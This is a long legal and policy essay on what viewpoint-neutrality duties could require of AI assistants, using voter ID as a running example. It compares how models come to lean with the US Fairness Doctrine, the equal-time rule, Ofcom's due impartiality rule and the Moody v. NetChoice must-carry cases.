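# What a legal duty of viewpoint neutrality could require of an AI assistant

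## How an assistant chooses what to say, and what neutrality means in law

Viewpoint neutrality means not favouring one side of a contested question. American courts developed the idea as a limit on governments, which may not punish speakers for their opinions. Governments have recently started to ask for something of the same name from AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that write replies to what people type. Some of these demands are in government purchasing rules, and others are in consumer or media law. They all depend on someone being able to tell a neutral answer from a slanted one.

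So far, only a minority of people ask an assistant about politics. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported a Pew Research Center figure of 8% for October, but Pew counted only people already using chatbots for the 2026 elections, not those who planned to. More people ask about current issues than about elections. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, about 23% said they used chatbots to learn more about a current issue.

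### Two accurate answers to one question

Americans still disagree, for example, on the question "Should voters have to show photo ID?" In November 2026, Nevada voters approved a voter ID amendment to their state constitution by a wide margin, while California voters rejected a similar one (Hartman, *Nevada Approves, California Rejects Voter ID*, 2026). *Voter ID Results* (Henderson, 2026) put the opposition in California at about 60% and reported that North Carolina approved a photo ID amendment the same day.

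Researchers can check parts of the question, such as whether an ID rule keeps eligible people from voting, whether it keeps some groups away more than others, and how often people vote under another person's name, which is the kind of fraud a photo could catch. Cantoni and Pons (2021), in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, looked for effects on turnout and fraud in a nationwide panel covering 2008 to 2018. They concluded that strict ID laws do not stop people from voting, and they found no effect on fraud, actual or perceived. They also found that campaigns became 4.7 percentage points more likely to contact non-white voters, which may have offset a modest effect of the laws on minority turnout. The fraud result is consistent with impersonation having been rare to begin with, but also with the laws having failed to catch it.

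Two people can accept every number in Cantoni and Pons and still vote differently on Nevada's amendment, because their votes also depend on questions that no panel study can answer. They may disagree about how many eligible voters it is acceptable to turn away to stop one false vote, whether citizens must prove who they are or the state must first prove that it needs to ask, and whether public confidence justifies a rule that catches hardly anyone.

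Now suppose an assistant gives this answer:

> Strict ID laws do not seem to keep people from voting. Cantoni and Pons reached that conclusion from US data for 2008 to 2018. In November 2026, voters in Nevada and North Carolina approved ID amendments to their state constitutions.

Or this one:

> Strict ID laws do not seem to prevent fraud. Cantoni and Pons found no effect on fraud in US data from 2008 to 2018. The laws may have modestly reduced turnout among non-white voters, but extra campaigning among them may have hidden the drop. In November 2026, California voters rejected a voter ID measure.

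Both use the same study, every sentence in them is accurate, and neither contains a recommendation. But someone who read only the first would probably think ID laws are harmless, and someone who read only the second would think they are useless.

### Where selection enters

The selection of what an assistant says begins in training, when a developer trains a language model, the program at the core of the assistant, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text contains more of some opinions than of others. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training sets of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by between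 1.66 and 6.29 to one. Most documents were neutral. In the largest set, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right.

The researchers then compared the positions in the documents with the positions the models took in eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was high, at 0.88, but each model's figure is based on only eight data points. Ceron and colleagues add that the correlation does not show that changing the text would change the model.

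A model fresh from this stage can continue a sentence but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, for instance by asking human raters which of several answers they prefer and adjusting the model towards those. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), discussed post-training in comments opposing a proposal on AI accuracy by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They argued that every developer has to make choices in post-training, so there is no untouched, purely factual model to go back to. The groups had an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to dispute, because somebody has to decide what the raters should look for, and even a representative group of raters would pass on the assumptions of its own time and place.

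It is less clear how much of an assistant's political lean comes from post-training. Ceron and colleagues followed one model family, OLMo 3, through its training stages and found that its positions already leaned the same way before post-training as after it. A law against deliberate steering would not cover a lean that came from the web pages in the training data.

The next influence is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The company running the assistant usually writes it. It may tell the model to give both sides of political questions, to offer no opinion, or to be brief. An instruction to be brief matters too, because the model then has to leave something out. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while post-training takes much longer to redo. A regulator who tests an assistant is therefore testing it with the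 prompt in use on that date.

Many assistants also look things up, a process called retrieval. The software sends a query to a search engine, picks some of the results and adds their text to the model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. "Voter ID suppression" and "voter ID election integrity" will bring up different pages, so the wording of the query affects which pages the model receives. The search engine's ranking has a larger effect, and another company may control it.

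The user also influences what the assistant says. Someone who asks for the best case against ID laws will get a different answer from someone who asks why anybody would oppose them, and that is reasonable. Saved preferences, uploaded documents and earlier messages also affect the answer. Similar requests sometimes get very different results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) reported that on a single day in April 2023 ChatGPT wrote him a false advertisement for aspirin as a protection against cancer but refused to write one for chocolate brownies. His aspirin request had included the words "for fun", and the different results could have been due to those words, the product or chance.

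An assistant's answer depends partly on chance. At each step the model gives a score to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a fragment of a word), and the software usually picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. If a word's score is z, its chance is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose an answer on photo ID can open with "Supporters" or "Opponents", and at T = 1 the chances are 60% and 40%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the chance of "Supporters" to about 69%, and when T is close to zero the answer nearly always opens with that word. At ordinary settings, two people who type the same question on the same day may see the two sides in opposite order, and the rest of each answer builds on its opening.

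To deal with this, Ceron and colleagues worded each of 239 political statements in six ways, paired each wording with twelve sets of instructions, and ran every combination 30 times, which produced 2,160 answers per statement. A model that kept switching between agreement and disagreement scored near zero. A regulator who collected one answer to one wording would learn very little about the assistant.

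### What a law could take hold of

Lawmakers who want neutral answers could separately regulate which sources the assistant uses, which arguments it gives, how it frames them, and whether it answers.

Sources are the easiest to inspect, since an assistant that searches the web commonly lists the pages it used. But both sample answers above would satisfy a rule about sources, because they use the same study. They differ in their arguments, because they include different findings from it. To regulate arguments, someone must first decide what an answer on photo ID should contain and how much space each point deserves. A rule could require equal space for both sides or space in proportion to the evidence, and an answer that meets the first requirement may well fail the second.

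Framing is the choice of words for facts that nobody disputes. After the November votes, VoteRiders (2026), a group that helps people get the ID they need to vote, wrote that California and Colorado had rejected proposals that "would have made voting harder for eligible citizens". *States Approve Photo ID Voter Requirements on Midterm Ballots*, by Bannister (2026) for the conservative site NewsBusters, described the measures that passed as "bolstering the integrity of their elections". An assistant that retrieves either page can adopt its wording along with its facts. A regulator could discourage the most loaded phrases, but the sample answers favor one side without using any of them.

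Refusals can also be slanted. An assistant that declines every question about voter ID treats both camps alike and helps neither, but one that writes a speech for the photo ID campaign and declines to write one for its opponents is plainly slanted, even if every word of the speech is true. Refusals are fairly easy to count, which makes them attractive to anyone designing a test. If the law penalised slanted answers but not refusals, a cautious company would have its assistant stop talking about politics.

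### Who owes neutrality to whom

People who call for neutral AI may have any of four legal ideas in mind, and arguments slide easily from one to another.

The First Amendment bars the government from treating private speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. Sunstein distinguishes viewpoint-based rules from two milder kinds. Under his scheme, a law forbidding assistants to criticise photo ID requirements would be viewpoint-based, and courts would almost certainly strike it down. A law forbidding them to discuss voting rules at all would be content-based but viewpoint-neutral. Courts distrust such laws too, but sometimes uphold them. A daily cap on messages, whatever their subject, would be content-neutral.

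In Sunstein's view, a model has no constitutional rights, so a challenge to any of these laws needs a human or corporate rights-holder. That could be the developer (if the answer counts as the developer's speech), the user who employs the model as an instrument, or the reader. For the reader's claim, Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, a 1972 case about a Belgian Marxist whom the US government refused a visa. Mandel had no First Amendment claim of his own, but the Supreme Court recognised that the American academics who had invited him had an interest in hearing him. It still let the refusal stand. Sunstein concedes that courts have yet to decide whether people have a similar right to hear from an AI.

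None of this restrains a private company. The Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors", a Supreme Court phrase that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote in arguing against the FTC. A developer could build an assistant that always argued for photo ID without violating the clause. A government buying an assistant for its own offices is in a different position because a customer can generally specify what it wants, and the US federal purchasing standards are based on that principle.

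The three groups go further and argue that even an evenly applied neutrality rule for private developers would be viewpoint discrimination, because it would forbid anyone to build a system around a point of view. That seems like a stretch under Sunstein's categories. A rule that requires every developer to present both sides applies in the same way whichever side a developer favours, so it seems closer to a content-based rule. Courts might well reject it anyway, but they would need a reason other than viewpoint discrimination.

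A duty to disclose is one that a seller owes its customers. It requires the company to tell users something about how an answer was produced, such as the contents of the system prompt, without restricting the answer itself. The assistant could keep arguing for photo ID as long as the company made that disclosure. The FTC proposal fits roughly in this category because, as its critics read it, a developer that put an undisclosed ideological aim ahead of accuracy could either change the system or attach a prominent disclaimer. Those critics call the disclaimer compelled speech, meaning speech the state requires a private party to make or carry, but they accept that other transparency rules would stand a better chance in court.

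A must-carry duty requires a distributor, such as a cable company or a social network, to carry material it might otherwise leave out. It protects the people who supply that material, and the audience benefits only indirectly. The duty fits an assistant badly because an assistant mostly composes text instead of passing along finished items. Retrieval is a partial exception, since lawmakers could require a search on voter ID to return pages from both sides of the debate. Even then, the model would not have to use anything in those pages.

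The balance duty comes closest to what people usually seem to want from a neutral assistant. It requires a speaker, traditionally a broadcaster, to present more than one side of a controversial matter for the benefit of the audience. Neither of the sample answers on photo ID would satisfy this duty by itself, but an assistant that gave each of them half the time might seem perfectly balanced to a regulator who read a thousand answers. A broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone, and a regulator can play back the recording. An assistant writes a new text for each person, so the law would have to specify whether the duty applies to every answer or only to its answers taken together.

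## Broadcasting: the US Fairness Doctrine and Britain's due impartiality rule

Broadcasting regulators have had to decide whether to judge each item separately or a broadcaster's output as a whole. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, judged the whole output under its Fairness Doctrine, a duty of balance that lasted from 1949 to 1987. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, still enforces its due impartiality rule, which lets a broadcaster spread the sides of an argument over several programmes only if the programmes are linked and reach a similar audience.

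### The Fairness Doctrine

The FCC's 1949 report *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* allowed stations to broadcast their own opinions as long as they gave other opinions a reasonable chance to be heard. The Supreme Court later summed up the Fairness Doctrine as two duties. A station had to cover public issues adequately, and its coverage had to reflect opposing views accurately. Without the first duty, a station could have met the second by avoiding public issues altogether. But the FCC rarely enforced the first duty, with one exception being a 1976 ruling against WHAR, a West Virginia radio station that had neglected the debate over strip mining.

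The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring broadcasts itself. A complainant had to name the programme and the issue, explain why the issue was controversial and important to the public, and give grounds for believing that the station had neglected the other side in its programming overall. Someone who objected to a talk show that favoured photo ID would also have needed to know how the station's news bulletins and Sunday debates had treated the subject.

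Even then, the FCC asked only whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, and it had no formula for how much time the other side should get. In its 1974 review of the doctrine, the FCC counted about 2,400 complaints in one year, of which it sent 94 to the stations for a reply. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) discusses the difficulty of getting proof among the reasons complaints failed.

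One successful complaint reached the Supreme Court. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the Rev. Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book against the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook demanded free airtime to respond, according to *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. The FCC sided with Cook under a companion rule on personal attacks, and the station challenged both the rule and the doctrine behind it.

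The Supreme Court upheld both in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The Court reasoned that stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies available, so the government had to choose who got a licence. Since nobody had a constitutional right to a licence, the government could require those who received one to share the frequency with other views. The public's right to hear a range of views outweighed the broadcaster's right to keep them off the air.

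The broadcasters replied that new technology had ended the scarcity, and that stations would drop controversial subjects to avoid giving away airtime. The Supreme Court found that nobody had shown the scarcity to be entirely over, since new uses for the spectrum had kept pace with the technology. It called the worry about dropped subjects speculative, and added that the FCC could act if stations did stop covering them. That answer relied on the duty to cover public issues, which the FCC seldom enforced. The Court also left open the possibility of reconsidering if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage.

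In its *Fairness Report* (1985), the FCC reversed its position and concluded that the doctrine discouraged controversial programmes and that the growth in outlets had made it unnecessary. Much of its evidence that the doctrine discouraged such programmes came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule repealed. Congress voted in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August. The Pew Research Center also attributes the repeal to the spread of cable and the risk of discouraging speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* describes later bills to restore the doctrine and others to stop the FCC from restoring it.

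### Whether it widened or chilled coverage

A law chills speech when people avoid saying lawful things because saying them could bring trouble or expense. The Fairness Doctrine could have done this by making some programmes more expensive to air. Suppose a station earns $1,000 from advertising in an hour of airtime, and a programme on photo ID carries a one-in-five chance that the station will have to give opponents a free hour. The programme then costs the station an extra $200 on average, plus any lawyers' fees, while a programme on gardening costs nothing extra.

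Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, described the doctrine as a tax on controversial speech. They reasoned that if the doctrine had deterred such speech, radio stations would offer more news and talk after deregulation. They compared programming from before and after, and found a large increase in news and talk.

That is decent evidence that the doctrine had discouraged some programming, but radio was also changing in other ways at the time. Music was moving to FM, which left AM stations needing other material, and satellites made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. Hazlett and Sosa also had no comparison group of American stations still under the doctrine. And they measured the amount of informational programming, not the range of opinion, so ten new talk shows would count as ten additions even if they all supported photo ID.

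The doctrine clearly put a missing view on the air in at least one case. The FCC ruled in 1967 that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations then ran anti-smoking messages, many of them free, until Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television took effect in 1971. Americans smoked less per person while the messages ran, although they were also hearing about the dangers from other sources. The case was exceptional, because the FCC later stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertisements.

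Politicians also found the complaints procedure useful. Gattuso (2007), in *Back to Muzak?*, quoted Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, on a strategy to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided that it was too expensive to continue. Gattuso was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the doctrine's return, but the admission comes from an official in a Democratic administration. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes two cases in which both parties abused the doctrine. A station could win every complaint and still lose money, so the FCC's low rate of rulings against stations is a poor measure of the doctrine's deterrent effect.

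### Equal time for candidates

The equal-time rule is older and narrower than the Fairness Doctrine, and it is still in force. If a station lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime, it must offer an equal opportunity to every other qualified candidate for the same office. The station records the free time in a public file, and opponents can then ask for theirs. The FCC (2026) explained in a notice to television stations that "equal" means comparable time and placement, so if one candidate appears in prime time, the station cannot give an opponent the same number of minutes at four in the morning.

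An official can check most of what the US equal time rule requires by looking at how long candidates were on air and when. In November 2024, for example, Kamala Harris appeared briefly on the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* during her presidential campaign. Nobody had to decide whether the sketch was fair to Donald Trump. NBC offered him equal time, which meant there was no violation, according to Terry and Ugland (2026) in *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule*.

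The rule can avoid that question because it applies only to candidates, so the campaigns for and against Nevada's photo ID amendment had no claim under it. If a candidate for governor had spent five minutes on television praising the amendment, the other candidates would have had a right to comparable time, but they could have used it to discuss any subject.

The exemptions are much harder to apply. Since 1959, equal time has not applied to genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries or live coverage of news events. To decide whether a programme counts as a news interview, the FCC asks whether it is regularly scheduled, who controls it, and whether the producers choose content and guests for their news value or for partisan purposes. The last question requires officials to judge the producers' motives.

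For years the FCC applied the exemption for news interviews generously, extending it even to *The Tonight Show* and Howard Stern's old radio show, as Terry and Ugland note. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, accused *The View*, a daytime talk show on ABC, of hosting Democratic candidates without offering time to Republicans. On January 21, 2026, the FCC announced that a 2006 decision exempting the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* covered only that programme. It added that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and encouraged stations wanting certainty to apply for a ruling. The law firm Wiley pointed out in a client alert, *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), that the same reasoning appeared to cover radio, although the notice addressed television.

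Some evidence suggested that guest lists were lopsided. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cited a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, of 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the last six months of 2025. But the equal-time rule applies to rival candidates for the same office, and a count by party does not show how many guests were running for office or how many Republicans had declined invitations.

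By February 2026 the FCC was formally investigating *The View*. In May, ABC's owner, Disney, petitioned for a declaration that the show was exempt, and ABC relied on a 2002 decision in which the FCC had already found the show exempt (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). More than 77,000 public comments had come in by July. The 2002 decision may not protect the show, because the FCC now stresses that each exemption depends on what the programme was like when the broadcaster applied.

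*The View* responded to the pressure by booking fewer candidates instead of inviting more Republicans. It began cutting back in February (Tani, 2026, *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*) and stopped having candidates on in the months before the elections (NPR, 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*). ABC also moved Jimmy Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, from television to YouTube, where the equal-time rule does not apply.

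This looks like the chilling effect that the Supreme Court had called speculative in 1969, but ABC was under other pressure besides the equal-time rule. In April 2026 the FCC opened an early review of the licences of ABC's eight local stations, and Disney and ABC sued in August (de Guzman, 2026, *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Targeting of ABC*). Carr said that the review was about discrimination in Disney's diversity programmes. On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review with a preliminary injunction. She relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Carr and, according to NPR, found that the review was retaliation for speech the administration resented. A network that fears for its licences might drop candidate interviews whatever the rule, even if there were none. The injunction did not settle whether *The View* is a news interview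 programme.

### What "due" means in Britain

British law requires impartiality from television and radio, and Ofcom sets out the details in its Broadcasting Code. All news must be duly impartial, as must any other programme that deals with political controversy or current public policy, including policies a government has already adopted. The rule would cover photo ID at British polling stations even if the parties stopped arguing about it. The broadcasting company must also keep its own opinions on such matters out of its programmes, whereas the FCC's 1949 report allowed stations to air theirs.

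The Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Ofcom adds that a programme need not give every view equal time or represent every argument. What is due depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. A science programme therefore does not have to give half its time to people who deny the science, a practice researchers call false balance. This flexibility also gives Ofcom a lot of discretion, and a broadcaster can't know in advance exactly what will be enough.

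Outside the news, a broadcaster may achieve due impartiality within one programme or over a series taken as a whole. Ofcom defines a series as programmes on the same service that deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, have an editorial link and are aimed at a similar audience. The broadcaster should normally tell the audience about the link on air. For major controversies, the Code requires an appropriately wide range of significant views, each given due weight, in every programme or in "clearly linked and timely" programmes.

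Ofcom applied this stricter rule to *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, an hour-long programme that GB News broadcast live in February 2024. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience with a general election approaching. Ofcom received 547 complaints. It did not object to the format and accepted that some of the questions were critical. But audience members could not respond to Sunak's answers, and the presenter did not challenge him to any meaningful extent. Sunak also criticised the Labour Party, and nobody presented Labour's position.

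GB News could still have complied by spreading the views over two programmes. However, it had no agreed follow-up to announce during the broadcast, and Ofcom counted this against it. Ofcom found the channel in breach in May 2024 and set a £100,000 fine that October, but agreed not to enforce the fine while the channel challenged the finding in court.

RT, a Russian state channel, had earlier tried a broader version of the same defence. Ofcom fined it £200,000 over programmes in 2018 about subjects such as the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. RT argued that the rest of the British media had already given viewers the other side. The High Court rejected its challenge in 2020 and the Court of Appeal agreed the next year, so a British broadcaster can't rely on its competitors to balance its output.

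### What carries over to an assistant

The scarcity argument does not carry over well to AI assistants, so a general Fairness Doctrine for them in the US would need a different justification. A developer needs no licence, and one company's model does not stop another's from working. Only a few companies can afford to build the best models, but that differs from the scarcity in *Red Lion*, which concerned frequencies that the government had to hand out. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down a right of reply in newspapers despite the high cost of starting a newspaper.

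Assistants also have no schedule, because users bring up the subjects. It made sense to require broadcasters to cover public issues because they choose what to cover. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is a duty to answer. Without that duty, companies could have their assistants refuse political questions, much as *The View* stopped inviting candidates. Refusing may be even easier for an assistant, because a broadcaster that drops a discussion of photo ID has to fill the time with something else.

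The lack of a shared recording makes complaints much harder. Someone who gets a slanted answer about photo ID may not know what it left out, and a campaigner against ID laws can't complain about the assistant's conversations with other people. The company may keep logs, but inspecting them would mean reading people's private questions. A regulator could instead send the assistant its own test questions and collect many replies.

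It would then have to decide what to calculate from those replies. It could score each one from −1, for wholly against photo ID, to +1, for wholly in favour. An assistant that chose at random between the previous section's two sample answers might have an average score of zero. That average is roughly what the Fairness Doctrine required, since it applied to a station's programming overall. But if each answer scores +1 or −1, the average distance from zero is 1, the largest possible. A person who asked once would see only one side, and if they asked again, they would have an even chance of seeing the same side.

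Ofcom's definition of a series deals with this problem better than anything in the American doctrine. Two answers given to two strangers have no editorial link and do not reach the same audience, so they could not balance each other. Each of the sample answers would have to stand by itself, and each would probably fail. The first leaves out the finding on fraud and the second leaves out the conclusion that strict laws do not stop people from voting. Neither reports what the two camps actually argue. Something like this would probably pass:

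> Cantoni and Pons found that strict ID laws do not stop people from voting and have no effect on fraud. Supporters say showing ID protects confidence in elections. Opponents say the state should not put an obstacle in front of eligible voters without evidence that it prevents fraud. In November 2026, voters in Nevada and North Carolina approved ID amendments, and California voters rejected a measure.

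The answer is only slightly longer than the originals, and it does not need equal word counts. It is harder to judge whether the answer gives each view due weight. Someone could object that the finding on fraud deserves more emphasis, or that the answer should explain why public confidence matters when the laws have no measurable effect. Ofcom usually makes such judgments one programme at a time, after a complaint, but an assistant's developer would have to turn them into general instructions before anyone had asked the question.

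The British approach is also awkward to apply when users ask for one side. The Code allows programmes with a strong personal view, provided that alternative viewpoints appear in the programme or elsewhere in a series. If someone asks an assistant for a speech in favour of photo ID, the assistant could write it and offer to write the opposing speech next. Writing the second speech would take seconds, which is far easier than arranging a follow-up programme with the leader of the opposition. But GB News got into trouble partly because it had no agreed second programme to announce, and the assistant would have no agreed second speech either. The user would have to accept the offer, and somebody drafting a campaign speech has little reason to.

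## Social media must-carry laws and the First Amendment

In 2021 Texas and Florida each passed a must-carry law that limited a social media platform's power to remove, hide or label its users' posts. The states wanted more balance on the platforms without requiring the companies to say anything new. Neither state had to work out what a balanced feed would look like, because both assumed that balance would follow if the platforms left everybody's posts alone.

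Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued on the platforms' behalf. The Supreme Court heard their cases in 2024 and sent them back to the lower courts. The resulting opinions are the closest American law has come to ruling on compulsory neutrality for AI assistants.

### What the two laws required

The Texas law, HB 20, applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. As the Supreme Court described it in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the law forbids these platforms to "censor" a post because of its viewpoint. Censoring includes removing the post, cutting off its advertising income and showing it to fewer people. A platform that removes a post must give the user a reason and deal with any appeal within 14 days.

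HB 20 lets a platform remove all posts on a subject. Texas's solicitor general told the Court that a platform could take down every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts supporting it. A platform that wanted to avoid the dispute over photo ID laws could therefore delete every post about them, but not only the posts calling them racist. A law that penalised slanted answers but not refusals would similarly let a developer comply by having its assistant refuse all questions on a subject.

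Florida's law, SB 7072, covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. A platform may not ban political candidates, use algorithms to promote or demote posts by or about them, or act against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. It must apply its own standards consistently and wait at least 30 days between changes to them. If it removes or alters a post, it must send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days.

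Texas's HB 20 would not apply to an ordinary assistant, because it covers services where people mainly post for other users. Florida's law defines a social media platform to include almost any "information service" or "system" that gives several people access to a server, so a large assistant might qualify. But most of the law's duties concern posts, which an assistant doesn't have.

### A newspaper, a cable system and a parade

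The case law starts with an earlier Florida statute, which gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked their record. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck it down because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job, although the Court had some sympathy for the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion. In 1986 it ruled similarly in a case where California had ordered a utility that put a newsletter in its billing envelopes to include material from a consumer group with different opinions.

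Federal must-carry rules required cable operators to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that operators exercise editorial judgment when they choose channels, so the First Amendment applied. But it upheld the rules three years later because their purpose was to keep local stations in business for households without cable, which was unrelated to the opinions those stations broadcast.

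In *Hurley* (1995), Massachusetts had required the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston to admit a gay and lesbian group they had turned away. The Court unanimously held that the organisers could exclude a message they disliked, even though they had let in nearly everyone else and the parade had no clear message of its own.

Not every host has this right. The Court has allowed California to make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, and Congress to make law schools admit military recruiters. Neither the mall nor the schools' recruiting services were expressing a message that the visitors would change. A company therefore has to show that it is expressing something itself before it can object that someone else's speech interferes with that expression.

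### What *Moody* decided

The two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether social media platforms meet that condition. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, thought that moderating posts was editorial judgment, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, thought it was not speech. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings without deciding whether either law was constitutional.

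The Court's reason was procedural. NetChoice and CCIA had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than a particular application of it. To win such a challenge under the First Amendment, they had to show that each law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, and nobody had made that comparison. The lower courts had concentrated on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage without considering how the laws might affect direct messages, Gmail or Uber.

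Someone challenging a neutrality law for assistants would have the same difficulty if the law covered every kind of answer, since people also use assistants for recipes and computer code. A developer would do better to challenge the law as it applied to political answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the platforms similar advice in a separate opinion.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, then explained the Fifth Circuit's error. A feed that a platform assembles under its own content standards is an expressive product, much like a newspaper's opinion page. The First Amendment protects the platform even if it carries nearly every post, and even if no reader would mistake a user's post for the company's own opinion.

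The Texas law's purpose was also a problem, because the state wanted to correct a mix of opinions that it thought was slanted against conservatives. Kagan wrote that it was not for government "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression". Texas said it was preventing "viewpoint discrimination", but she pointed out that the phrase describes something governments may not do. A private company that prefers some opinions to others is exercising the freedom that this ban protects.

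Five justices joined the whole opinion. A sixth, Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined its general principles but not their application to Texas, and the other three agreed only with the decision to send the cases back. Joel Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, treats the discussion of feeds as dicta, or remarks that do not bind other courts (Thayer (2026), *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*). One can argue this because the Court did not need those remarks to set the rulings aside. But Kagan wrote them to keep the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistake, and a lower court would take a risk by ignoring them.

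### Algorithms, and the cases since 2024

In a footnote to the majority opinion, Kagan said that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, without regard to any content standards. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether any human being has chosen to exclude a message when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines what counts as hateful.

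In Texas, NetChoice and CCIA (2025) again asked the trial court to strike down HB 20's central provisions entirely or, failing that, to block the law wherever their members' websites curate users' posts (*Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*).

The Florida case has gone further. In June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida declined to rule for either side without a trial (*Order Denying Summary Judgment*). He thought many applications of the law were unconstitutional, but the evidence did not yet show how they compared with the legitimate ones. Washington County News had reported a trial date of September 8 in *Tech law fight continues into 2026*.

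Florida's lawyers argued that the First Amendment does not cover feeds because algorithms choose posts to keep people on the platform. Hinkle disagreed because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. He concluded that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", which combines human judgment with algorithms or AI. He added that a platform's use of algorithms could still matter when a court weighs the government's reasons. A platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them scrolling might have to accept rules that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

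Hinkle also thought that two of Florida's duties, including the duty to apply standards consistently, were probably too vague to enforce against at least some platforms. He wrote that consistency is "often in the eye of the beholder", and he objected to severe penalties for a platform whenever a jury found two moderation decisions inconsistent.

Such a duty would be harder for an assistant to meet than for a platform. An assistant that follows its developer's written rules on politics 99.9% of the time and gives ten million political answers a day would break those rules 10,000 times daily. Hinkle remarked that a decision made by a pre-programmed algorithm would be hard to call inconsistent, but an assistant that picks its words partly at random can treat two identical requests differently.

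The other doubtful duty was the ban on using algorithms to rank posts by or about candidates. The statute's definition of ranking includes placing a post either above or below another. Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" unless a platform shut down, because every post in a feed must appear above or below another. Florida's lawyers replied that the law meant chronological order, which the text does not mention.

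### Whether an assistant's answer is anyone's speech

Under *Moody*, the First Amendment protects companies that compile other people's speech. An AI assistant's developer might have an easier case, because the assistant writes the text itself. Lawyers disagree about whether it matters that people wrote the posts in a Facebook feed, but nobody wrote the assistant's answer on photo ID before the user asked for it.

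In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects an AI assistant's answers as the developer's expression. The developer selects the training data, sets the goals of post-training and decides what the assistant should refuse to do. Barthold compares these choices to those of a newspaper editor or a parade organiser, and rejects the idea that a human must also choose each output for it to be protected.

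The comparison to content moderation fits some answers better than others. Suppose a developer instructs its assistant to present both sides of voting questions and never recommend one. That instruction is a lot like Facebook's Community Standards, because it is a general judgment, made by people in advance, about what the product should say. An editorial choice is harder to find if the developer has never thought about voter ID and its assistant leans against ID laws because the web pages in its training data did.

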